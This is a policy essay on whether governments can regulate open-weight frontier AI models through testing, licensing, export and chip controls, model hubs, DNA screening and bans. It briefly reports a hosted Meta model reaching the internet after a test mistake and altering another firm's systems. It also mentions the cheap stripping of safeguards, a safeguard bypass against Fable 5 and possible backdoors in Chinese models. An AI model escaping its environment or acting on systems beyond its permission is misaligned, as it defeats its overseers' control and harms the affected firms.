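New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to follow California's law closely. The act requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours. It doesn't apply until January, so nobody can have broken it yet. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns frontier developers. How much of such a law can still be enforced after an open release depends on whether it regulates the developer's own conduct or what happens to every copy of the model.

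California's SB 1047 would originally have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down completely. Critics objected that nobody could do this to a downloaded model, and legislators then limited the requirement to copies and derivatives that the developer controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

SB 1047's other duties would still have been hard for a publisher of weights to meet. Developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The original developer would have kept this responsibility for a fine-tuned version unless whoever fine-tuned it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million. The bill therefore explicitly covered the cheap removal of safeguards, which the EU's rule on modifiers leaves out.

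In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue that developers of open-weight frontier models couldn't have complied with California's SB 1047, because they can't enforce safeguards on other people's copies, repair those copies or prevent harmful uses. This may overstate the effect of the bill's final text, which required only reasonable care. But a developer who knew that someone could remove its safeguards for $200 would have had trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care, at least if the model was dangerous without them. SB 53 dropped both the shutdown requirement and the duty of care for derivatives, so developers can comply and still publish their weights.

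### The federal review

The US government has no comparable law. In August 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of the risks of new frontier models, but apparently left out open-weight ones. MacCarthy attributes the omission partly to lobbying by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. He doubts that the review is truly voluntary for the companies it covers, since the government could threaten them with export controls.

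The exclusion is odd, as Meta's plans show. Its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet because of a mistake in an outside company's test, and altered another firm's systems. Meta then planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. That could let the newer model avoid a review that would apply to a hosted one, even though Meta couldn't withdraw the weights if a similar fault turned up later.

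Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards to find out what it would do in the wrong hands. The result is more useful when the release will be open, because it arrives while the developer can still decide against publishing. This answers one defence of the exclusion, which is that testing an open model's safeguards achieves nothing if users can remove them. MacCarthy answers that people can also strip safeguards from closed models by fine-tuning or distilling them, but this is a weaker argument because hosts can sometimes stop such tampering.

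### China's rules for its own developers

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues note that the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with unexpected abilities in advanced models.

China's generative AI rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a chatbot there must keep illegal content out of its answers. If the service could influence public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register the service. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025, so Chinese officials apply these rules routinely.

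A Beijing company that builds a public chatbot on Kimi K3 must follow China's generative AI Measures, whether it uses Moonshot's servers or its own. Someone in Germany who downloads K3 has no duties under them, and neither does a Chinese laboratory that uses it only for internal research. It isn't clear that uploading weights to a foreign hub counts as a service. The Measures also require providers to act against users who break the law and to keep records, which only works if there is a provider between the user and the model. China's control over its own open models therefore depends on there being such a provider, which European and American regulators also look for.

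### Bans on abusive images

Laws against abusive images matter more for open weights because they apply to people who use or sell a tool, regardless of who developed the model. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban covers selling such systems in the EU, putting them into service and using them. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

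On the first day the Commission also used the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online platforms, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about "nudification" apps. These inquiries could make such apps harder to find, even when they run on an open-weight model that no developer can withdraw, but they don't affect someone who already has the model and needs no app.

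The EU AI Act doesn't impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the police would probably have to rely on national criminal law against a person who makes child abuse imagery or non-consensual intimate images at home. Possessing child abuse imagery is already a serious crime in most countries. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Prosecutors still need to find the person, and they may never learn of an image that stays on a private computer.

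### Which duties survive publication

| Duty | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Test the model and document the risks before release | None |
| Publish a safety plan or a summary of training data | None |
| Report serious incidents | The developer learns only of those that others discover and report |
| Protect the weights from theft | The duty loses its purpose for that model |
| Monitor how people use the model | The developer can do so only on its own service |
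| Fix a fault found later | The developer can publish a new version that users may ignore |
| Withdraw or recall the model | Official downloads stop but existing copies remain |

According to Özcan and colleagues, the EU's code of practice acknowledges that open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, and encourages developers to focus on earlier safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

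These laws are best at identifying a responsible party, the first task of enforcement, because companies such as Moonshot, Meta and Amazon release models under their own names. They do much less to identify the people who alter those models. Authorities can find out what a developer did by demanding its records, but they can't see how people use the models privately. No public case has tested whether a regulator could attribute a harm to one version of an open-weight model and then divide the blame between its developer and the person who changed it. The Commission hasn't yet sanctioned any provider of a general-purpose model, open or closed, or publicly used its power to have a model corrected.

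### Developers with nothing in the jurisdiction

Sanctions are even harder to enforce when the developer has no staff or property in the EU. The requirement to appoint a representative is meant to solve this. According to Friedl (2025), a developer that fails to appoint one risks restrictions on its model and a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, and authorities may also fine the representatives.

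Requiring a representative works for a company that wants to stay on good terms with the Commission. But under Article 54, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a representative who believes the developer is breaking the law must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore loses its local contact when it receives the warning. A developer whose model is free, open-source and below the systemic-risk threshold doesn't need a representative.

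The Commission could still fine a company that had no one in Europe, but it might not be able to collect. Courts generally don't enforce another country's regulatory fines without an agreement to do so. European privacy regulators have had this trouble with Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photographs on the internet. In 2024 the Dutch regulator announced a €30.5 million fine and said it was investigating whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. Clearview replied that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and that the decision was unenforceable.

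Clearview kept its database on its own servers, so in principle a court with power over the company could have ordered changes that affected every user. If a developer in the same position had published a model, even a successful case against its directors would not change the copies people had already downloaded. Moonshot has more reason to cooperate than Clearview did if it wants to sell its hosted service to European businesses, but an anonymous group that uploads a model and sells nothing lacks that incentive.

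## Can a government stop or set conditions on a release?

A government has the most control over a model before the developer uploads it, while the weights are still on one company's machines. Once people have copied the model, no fine can bring it back. Before release, the government could test the model and block it if it fails, require a licence, limit early access to vetted users, or restrict the chips and data used to train it. These measures work best on developers subject to that government's laws, and many of the strongest open-weight models come from China.

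### Testing with the power to block

Amodei proposes mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended). Anthropic's statement welcomes proposals that would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Özcan and colleagues similarly want a risk assessment, rather than commercial pressure or a general belief in openness, to determine how openly a developer may release a model.

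The developer knows its model best, but it has a conflict of interest in deciding whether the model passes because it loses money by delaying release. Government institutes don't have that conflict. The British and American institutes finished their cyber evaluation of Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights, so a short test could fit into the gap Moonshot already leaves between selling access and releasing the weights. Biological tests might take longer, and neither institute had the power to make Moonshot wait.

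No American authority has a general power to stop a release or set conditions on it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 explicitly rejected mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). The administration instead asks developers to cooperate voluntarily, though Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026) describes the arrangement as backed by the threat of immediate export controls.

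The evidence is a harder problem, because tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction, even after extensive evaluation. The strongest models may therefore never qualify for release if developers have to prove safety, but some dangerous models will get through if the authority has to prove danger instead.

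Suppose, using invented numbers, that five of every 100 models submitted are too dangerous to publish, and that a test catches 80% of those but wrongly fails 10% of the rest. The test would stop four dangerous models and nine or ten harmless ones, and pass one dangerous model. Nobody could correct that model once its weights were public, so an authority has good reason to set a stricter pass mark for open release, even though this would block more harmless models.

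Governments also need a way to act when a model fails a test. MacCarthy argues in Tech Policy Press that mandatory reviews will be ineffective unless governments ban the models that fail. Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States consider restricting open release one of the strongest safeguards available, but that there is no clear procedure for imposing a restriction after a worrying result.

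A workable procedure would probably let the developer appeal, offer the model only as a hosted service, or change it and try again. Changing it may not help much, since K3.1 Pro kept most of its hacking skill even without cybersecurity data in its training. An authority would have to say in advance how much skill was acceptable. Testing models partway through training would also help, since a developer that has already spent hundreds of millions of dollars will strongly resist starting again.

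### Licences and vetted users

A testing rule might let a developer publish unless the authority objected by a deadline, whereas a licensing rule makes the developer wait for permission, so a slow official can stop a release without refusing it. A licence can also carry conditions, such as protecting the weights from theft before publication and telling the authority about faults found later.

Staged release lets a small group use a model before everyone else. Anthropic first gave Mythos to a few dozen security vendors, large technology companies and the US government. In June the government began choosing the group itself. Two weeks after the Commerce Department restricted Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On the same day,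 another developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners, and that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports both decisions.

The episode is a poor template for a licensing system. The restrictions followed a report from an Amazon researcher who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Reddie, Anthropic replied that the same method worked on models that had been on the market for months, which suggests that Fable 5 added less risk than officials feared. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal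 Register, where the government publishes its rules. Other developers therefore had no official standard to design for.

Staging works differently when the vetted users receive the weights themselves. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a public forum. If each of n recipients has a chance q of leaking the files, and the recipients act independently, then:

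chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 100 recipients each have an independent 1% chance of leaking the model file, the chance of at least one leak is 63%. Hosted access avoids this risk because vetted users never hold the file. A few months of hosted access would let defenders use the new model to look for security flaws before attackers could run it privately. However, the slow repair of exposed Ollama servers suggests that many organisations would not fix those flaws in time.

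Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American laboratories antitrust protection if they meet conditions on releasing models. The laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation. To claim this protection, a laboratory would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passed an independent risk evaluation. This would give developers a reason to accept testing, but a company that didn't want the protection could ignore the conditions.

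### Why export controls stop at publication

Export controls look like a ready-made licensing system, because the Commerce Department can already forbid a transfer until it grants permission. The department's 12 June order required a licence before any foreign person, even one living in the United States, could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Khawam explains that Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone.

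An order to stop or restrict the release would not work on Kimi K3, because its weights are already public. A licence controls what a supplier passes to a recipient, and US export rules generally don't cover information that is freely available to the public. Someone in Iran can download K3 from a third party without asking Moonshot. Export controls can still apply earlier, while a model's weights are private, while a stronger model is available only through its host, or while a developer is trying to get chips.

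The Biden administration tried to control the weights of closed models in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), the rule would have required a licence to send those weights anywhere in the world if training had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. It would also have covered weights that foreign companies had trained on American chips. The Commerce Department didn't think any existing model had reached the threshold.

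Published weights were exempt from the licence requirement. The exemption also covered the weights of any closed model trained with less computing than the largest published one, so each bigger open release would have freed more closed models from control. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that a foreign developer that had trained a model on American chips could avoid the licence by publishing the weights.

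The exemption had some logic, because restricting exports of a file that anyone can download would achieve nothing. But the rule could not have prevented a dangerous open release, and may have encouraged one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and formally did so in November 2026. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says nobody enforced the rule, so there is no evidence of how developers would have responded.

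It is unsettled whether the Commerce Department could order Amazon or Meta not to upload a new model. The department based its June order on its power to place temporary controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mondaq calls it novel to treat a model, or access to one, as an export. Harvard Law Review also questions whether letting someone use a hosted model is an export. The department might have an easier case against an upload, since the developer would be sending a file abroad. But blocking the upload would mean forbidding a publication, which raises a constitutional problem.

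U.S. officials may not want the power to stop or set conditions on a release. In August 2025, White House official Michael Kratsios suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025).

### Chips, rented computing and distillation

Governments can also make the next model harder to build. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China for several years, but Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore and elsewhere, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts. The Commerce Department released a rule against this on 16 November, and it took effect three days later.

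Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A chip's rating is roughly:

rating = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a rating of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s. In practice a chip might average 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, so 760 of them could do the following:

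| Job | Operations | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Kimi K3 on 300 million tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 10 minutes |
| Training a 40-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of another model's output | 2.4 × 10²³ | 9 days |
| Training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10²⁵ | Just over a year |
| Repeating the largest Chinese training runs so far | About 2 × 10²⁵ | Just over two years |

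The rule thus makes it hard to train a frontier model on rented American chips, but leaves plenty of computing power to alter or distill one. The last row uses an Epoch AI estimate from October, and the second row does not count what it takes to produce the trillion tokens.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a company can't avoid the limit by splitting a job among linked data centres. If a data centre won't provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes the supplier knew who they were. Chips already installed abroad can also fall under the rule if their owner later rents them to Chinese companies on this scale, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for American companies.

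The rule may be open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau used to advise that its regulations did not cover renting out computing power, and that the bureau had pressed Congress for a law giving it this authority. The bureau now says that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023, which surprised companies that had read the earlier rules differently. It is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

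None of this distinguishes between open and closed models. The rule applies to ByteDance, which keeps its best models closed, as much as to Moonshot, and it leaves Amazon free to train and publish another Ergo. It slows certain developers, so it slows open releases only when those developers make them. Amodei accepts that chip controls help only indirectly with misuse, by making it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law.

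A delay might still be enough if the aim is to give defenders a few more months. Amodei argues that, without American chips, China can't build more powerful models than the United States because it makes too few of its own. As of 20 October, no released Chinese model was thought to have used 10²⁶ operations. But earlier export controls didn't prevent Kimi K3.1 Pro from coming within about three months of the best hosted model, and nobody knows how the gap would have changed with more or fewer chips. Just Security concludes that export controls may cause a delay but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

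Controls may even encourage Chinese companies to publish their models' weights. Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* observes that open weights let Chinese models spread abroad without an export licence. A laboratory with too few chips to serve foreign customers can also rely on foreign inference providers to run its models for them.

Distillation partly makes up for the shortage of chips. Amodei thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, because it takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. Hosts could catch more distillation if they shared what they found about suspicious accounts. That would probably widen the lag, but it would protect only hosted models. Each open release gives later developers a stronger model to distill from, and no company can supervise how they use it.

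### Whether weights are speech

An American licensing law would raise First Amendment questions, because the amendment restricts the government's power to prevent publication. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way.

The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He needed a licence from the State Department to share it, and the department refused to license either the source code or his academic paper about it. As Lawfare recounts, a district court held that both were speech and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a ban imposed before publication. An appeals court agreed in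 1999 but later withdrew its ruling so that the case could be reheard. The government then relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding precedent.

Other courts were divided. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington let the State Department restrict the export of a disk of encryption code, although people could freely export a book containing the same code. In 2000 another appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

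That reasoning is hard to apply to weights. Bernstein wrote code that other mathematicians could read, whereas nobody writes the 2.8 trillion numbers in Kimi K3 or can read ideas from them. The government could argue that it is regulating what a machine does, as it does with medical devices. But scientists publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and people use the models to write. A court might accept that publishing weights deserves some protection and still uphold a narrow restriction on a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

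A 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, *Freedman v. Maryland*, suggests which safeguards a licensing law would need. The Court required censors to decide quickly and, if they wanted to stop a film, to go to court themselves and prove that it wasn't legally protected. The judge also had to rule promptly. An AI licensing law with similar safeguards would publish limits on specific abilities, such as designing pathogens, set a deadline after which the developer could release the model, and forbid officials to consider political opinions in the model's output. The June letters to Anthropic would have fallen well short of this, since they were unpublished and took effect before any judge had seen them.

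These safeguards conflict with the case for a strict pass mark. Putting the burden of proof on the government protects developers from arbitrary officials, but it also means the government must allow the release of a dangerous model if nobody can yet demonstrate the danger. Congress could reduce the conflict by limiting the licence to a few catastrophic abilities and allowing a short ban on publication while tests continue. Some conflict would remain, because a court may want proof before researchers can produce it.

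### Developers in other countries

An American licensing law, however well drafted, would not require the Chinese laboratory Moonshot to apply for a licence. The day after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models, Z.ai, another Chinese laboratory, released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and advertised access to it as borderless, according to another Lawfare article. If the United States held back only its own open models, Chinese ones would face less competition.

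Amodei therefore says that testing has to be global, and that even the Chinese Communist Party would have to take part. The American and Chinese governments would need to agree on which abilities make a model too dangerous to publish, use tests that both trust, and promise to hold back models that fail. They would also need a way to catch cheating. A Chinese company is unlikely to send unpublished weights to an American agency, so each country might have to test its own developers. If Beijing passed a model that should have failed, American testers could discover this by running the same tests on the published weights, but by then anyone could have downloaded them.

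Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-assisted biological weapons may be possible because it would serve China's interests too. Presidents Biden and Xi set a modest precedent in November 2024 when they agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, though they set up no inspections. Talks since then don't seem to have produced a common test for new models or a promise by either country to withhold models that fail it.

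China can also restrict its own developers without any agreement. On 16 October its Ministry of Commerce published draft rules that would require a licence to export the core technology of leading models, including their weights. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a model would need a licence if it used at least 10²⁶ training operations, had at least two trillion parameters, or ranked in the global top ten by measures such as performance, use or training efficiency. The parameter threshold matters most for now because it covers Kimi K3 and three other recent Chinese models that the computing threshold would miss. A laboratory could avoid it by keeping a model just under two trillion parameters.

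The draft exempts weights that are already public. ChinaTalk pointed out that this gives companies a reason to publish quickly. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro, which is over the parameter limit, a week after the draft appeared and soon published the weights. The timing is consistent with ChinaTalk's point, but Moonshot must have begun developing the model well before the draft appeared.

In the meantime, exporters have to register covered technology. It isn't clear that a free upload counts as an export, although the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract. The draft has not yet stopped large open releases such as K3.1 Pro.

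The draft also had purposes other than safety. ChinaTalk groups its controls on frontier models with controls that seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property. Officials might therefore refuse a licence for a commercially valuable model that poses little danger, or grant one for a dangerous model that is no longer worth keeping secret. That would reduce the number of open releases without necessarily preventing the ones that worry Amodei.

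Observers disagree about whether Beijing will restrict open models. CNAS sees the draft as a potential shift in China's longstanding support for openness, and asks in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* what this would mean for countries that want AI independent of foreign control. Thorbecke's Straits Times article, *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, argues that Beijing is making clear that it can cut off the supply but isn't doing so. In August, Webster (2026) had noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping called for open source and for "security and controllability" in the same speech, and concluded that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

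Some developers have withheld model weights for business reasons. In spring 2026, Alibaba and Z.ai offered Qwen3.6-Plus and GLM-5-Turbo, respectively, only as hosted services. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes this to the need to make money, since Chinese laboratories have far less investment than American ones. But DeepSeek and Moonshot kept publishing weights, and Z.ai and Alibaba later released the weights of stronger models. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* suggests watching for laboratories that used to publish the weights of their best model and now release only a closed one.

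If Beijing did stop Chinese laboratories from releasing model weights, the strongest new open weights would probably come from Amazon, Meta and Mistral, which American or European authorities could regulate more easily. These companies are also further behind the frontier, so it would take somewhat longer for a given capability to become openly available. But a single capable developer in a country that allows release could still make a model available everywhere.

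## What can still be governed once weights are public?

Once a model is available everywhere, no government can control its weights. Governments can still regulate the sites that distribute it, the companies that run it for customers and the businesses that build products on it. They can also protect whatever people might use it to attack. The fifth premise of the ungovernability argument is that these points of control aren't good enough.

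Dries Buytaert, who created the web-publishing software Drupal, thinks the law should make whoever controls a choice responsible for it. His *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es, compares AI to drink-driving. American states limit drivers' blood alcohol, but they also license bars, and in many states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. Likewise, Moonshot would be responsible for how it tested Kimi K3, Hugging Face for the files it distributes, a software company for what it lets K3 do, and users for deliberate misuse.

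### Model hubs

A hub decides what it stores and who can download it. Buytaert would make hubs responsible for checking that files are intact and showing where a model came from. A stricter rule could require them to identify people who download the most capable models, or to remove derivatives whose makers have stripped the safeguards.

Removing those derivatives would affect many people who couldn't make one themselves. Tse and colleagues sort possible misusers by skill, from ordinary users who rely on ready-made tools to teams with resources comparable to a developer's. If Hugging Face removed the derivatives, many would-be fraudsters would have to look elsewhere or learn to make their own.

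Removing altered models from hubs would not stop the people who altered them, anyone who already had a copy, or anyone willing to use a foreign hub or a file-sharing network. Hubs would also miss altered models uploaded under harmless names. People can also get around identity checks. Meta asks people to give their details and accept its licence before they download Llama models from Hugging Face, but other users have uploaded copies that anyone can download without doing so.

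### Inference providers and cloud companies

A company that sells access to K3 could do nearly everything that Moonshot does on its own servers. The law could require it to verify customers, keep logs, filter dangerous requests and report serious abuse. Tse and colleagues regard checks like these, by hubs and the companies that deploy models, as the main controls left after a release.

Such a rule would reach a lot of people. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites a congressional report's finding that 60% of American requests through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. But that figure leaves out everyone who runs a model privately, and the rule wouldn't reach them or customers of providers in countries without a similar rule.

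The November US chip rule shows that a government can make data centres investigate their customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers customers who train or provide models on behalf of Chinese companies, so a data centre has to check whom its customers are working for. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security too far.

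The rule's threshold is far too high to catch someone running a downloaded model. One copy of K3 fits on about 20 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each rated at 15,800 units:

20 × 15,800 = 316,000 units

The threshold is 12 million units, or 38 times as much. A rule meant to catch a single rented copy of K3 would therefore also cover many universities and ordinary businesses. It might still miss misuse, because a cloud company that rents out bare machines often doesn't know what its customers run on them.

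### Businesses that use the models

Businesses are easier to regulate because regulators can identify, locate and penalize them. The congressional report, which Republicans on two House committees published in November, examined how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DoorDash told the committees that it treats everything the model receives, produces or proposes as untrusted. It also accepts only secure file formats and checks cryptographically that nobody has tampered with the files.

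A law could require precautions like DoorDash's from anyone who uses a capable model commercially. In Buytaert's example, an AI agent proposes deleting an article from a website. The website's software determines whether the agent has permission, whether anyone can undo the deletion and whether the system records it. These controls work equally well for K3 and Claude because they restrict how the model can affect the business's own systems.

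Liability gives businesses a reason to take such precautions. Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes companies that deploy modified models liable for defects. EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model would probably not be liable, though a company that built the same model into a product would be.

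Rules for businesses would mostly prevent accidents and carelessness. They would not stop a gang from using K3 to write malware, since the gang sells no product and files no reports.

### DNA makers and software makers

Someone planning an attack also needs things that a model can't supply. DNA-synthesis companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends. A terrorist who wanted to build a virus from a model's instructions might well need their services, wherever the model ran. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* identifies oversight of DNA synthesis and safeguards on the models themselves as two critical chokepoints. It also describes current American measures as ill-equipped for the threat.

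A law could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences and to check who the customer is. Customer checks may matter more as AI improves. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that nobody can yet reliably predict what a new biological design will do, so filters that look for known dangers will miss novel ones. It proposes checking users of AI biology tools in three tiers, much as banks check customers to prevent money laundering. These checks depend on a host to carry them out, but similar checks on DNA orders would also cover people who use downloaded models.

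People could still evade the rule by ordering from a country without it, using their own synthesis machine, or growing a pathogen from an existing sample. Physical evidence also helps only if someone looks for it. The Counterfactual's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* describes an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, where investigators found thousands of vials, some possibly containing dangerous pathogens. Authorities had known since 2023 that its operator might have links to Las Vegas, but they didn't find a second laboratory there until January 2026, after a separate tip.

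The forum post *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* accepts that much better DNA screening could reduce the danger. But its author expects many deaths if developers publish sufficiently capable models before such defences exist. On this view, DNA screening is a reason to allow releases only after it has improved.

Software makers can do something similar for hacking, because attackers can't exploit a repaired flaw, whatever model they have. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws within 24 hours. Most of its other duties, including security updates, start in December 2027. Volunteers who maintain free software mostly fall outside the act, although companies everywhere depend on their work. Some volunteer projects have good procedures anyway. Drupal's security team, for example, keeps privately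 reported flaws secret until a repair is ready and then tells every site owner to upgrade, though the owners still have to install the upgrade themselves.

### Banning a named model

A government could forbid companies to host a model, sell access to it or use it at all, instead of regulating how they use it. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Jennifer Tridgell and Chinmayi Sharma (2026) ask what such a ban would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. JP Schnapper-Casteras, writing for the Atlantic Council, raises some of the difficult cases, such as whether an American company could keep running a banned Chinese model on its own servers, and what to do about a version that an American start-up had improved or that someone later hosted in Europe.

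Most companies would probably obey a ban, because they have lawyers, auditors, and employees who might report them. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies how people use AI at work, has argued that a ban would work on companies. The AI reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, agrees but objects that a ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while others downloaded the model anyway. Amodei made the same objection in July.

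Whether that objection succeeds depends on what the ban is for. If officials fear that a Chinese model contains a backdoor, the danger is to the businesses using it, and a ban would protect those businesses even if no one else obeyed it. If officials fear that criminals will use the model for hacking, the same ban would not stop the criminals. It would also take the model away from defenders, such as the investigators at Hugging Face who used GLM 5.2 in July.

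MacCarthy, who wants governments to ban models that fail a safety test, compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He replies that many governments have banned guns and made the public much safer. He thinks a ban would reach the hubs and cloud companies that most people need, and would drive dangerous models into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold. He thinks the real difficulty is with countries beyond the reach of American law, and that the United States could bargain more effectively with China if it made access to the American market conditional on passing the tests.

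The comparison with guns shows that a law can be useful even if some criminals ignore it. Much harm comes from people who are impulsive, lazy or unskilled, and some of them would give up if they couldn't find the model on a well-known site. Making possession a crime would also let police act before an attack. But somebody has to make and smuggle each gun, whereas anyone can copy a file for almost nothing. Child abuse imagery, another of MacCarthy's examples, is a closer match because it also consists of files. Bans on it let police arrest people and seize their computers, though the material still circulates.

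MacCarthy probably overstates how much people depend on American companies. Someone can get a small model from a foreign hub and run it at home. But K3 needs a rack of expensive chips, so a ban that made American clouds refuse to run it would stop many people who couldn't buy their own chips. A ban would therefore work best against users of the largest models who have little money, and worst against governments, rich gangs and anyone for whom a small model is enough. That might reduce ordinary crime a good deal, but it would be much less reassuring about a pandemic, which a single determined group could cause.

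### What Washington has done

The United States doesn't seem to have banned any open-weight model from general commercial use by December 2026. In July the White House preferred bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. That month Uren thought the government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Lawfare reported in September that officials were still considering whether to list Moonshot and whether to issue an order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the administration hadn't listed any of the developers over distillation by mid-October.

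Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. The China FIREWALL Act, which two members of the House introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use or buy models from "foreign entities of concern". It would also stop them buying software that relies on such models, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. A company could still sell a product built on K3 to private customers but, outside those exceptions, not to federal agencies.

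The Senate's proposed defence authorisation act would require the Defense Department to ban models from a longer list of Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. The ban would also cover derivatives, including those made by merging or distilling the originals. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October.

Limits on government purchasing are fairly easy to enforce, because a supplier has to sign a contract and can lose it for lying. The rule on derivatives would be harder to apply, since technical tests work less well on merged and distilled models. Zhou expects contractors to use Chinese models less as a precaution, so the effect could spread beyond the government. These limits would not affect people who don't want government contracts.

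The Treasury and the White House science office have also discussed making companies disclose that they use Chinese models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Freedom Bunker (2026). They hadn't adopted the idea by late November. Disclosure would give officials a list of users, which they currently lack, but it would include only companies willing to report themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said a notice on a company's website would achieve nothing. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service, has already received letters from two congressmen, so a notice might at least expose a company to political pressure.

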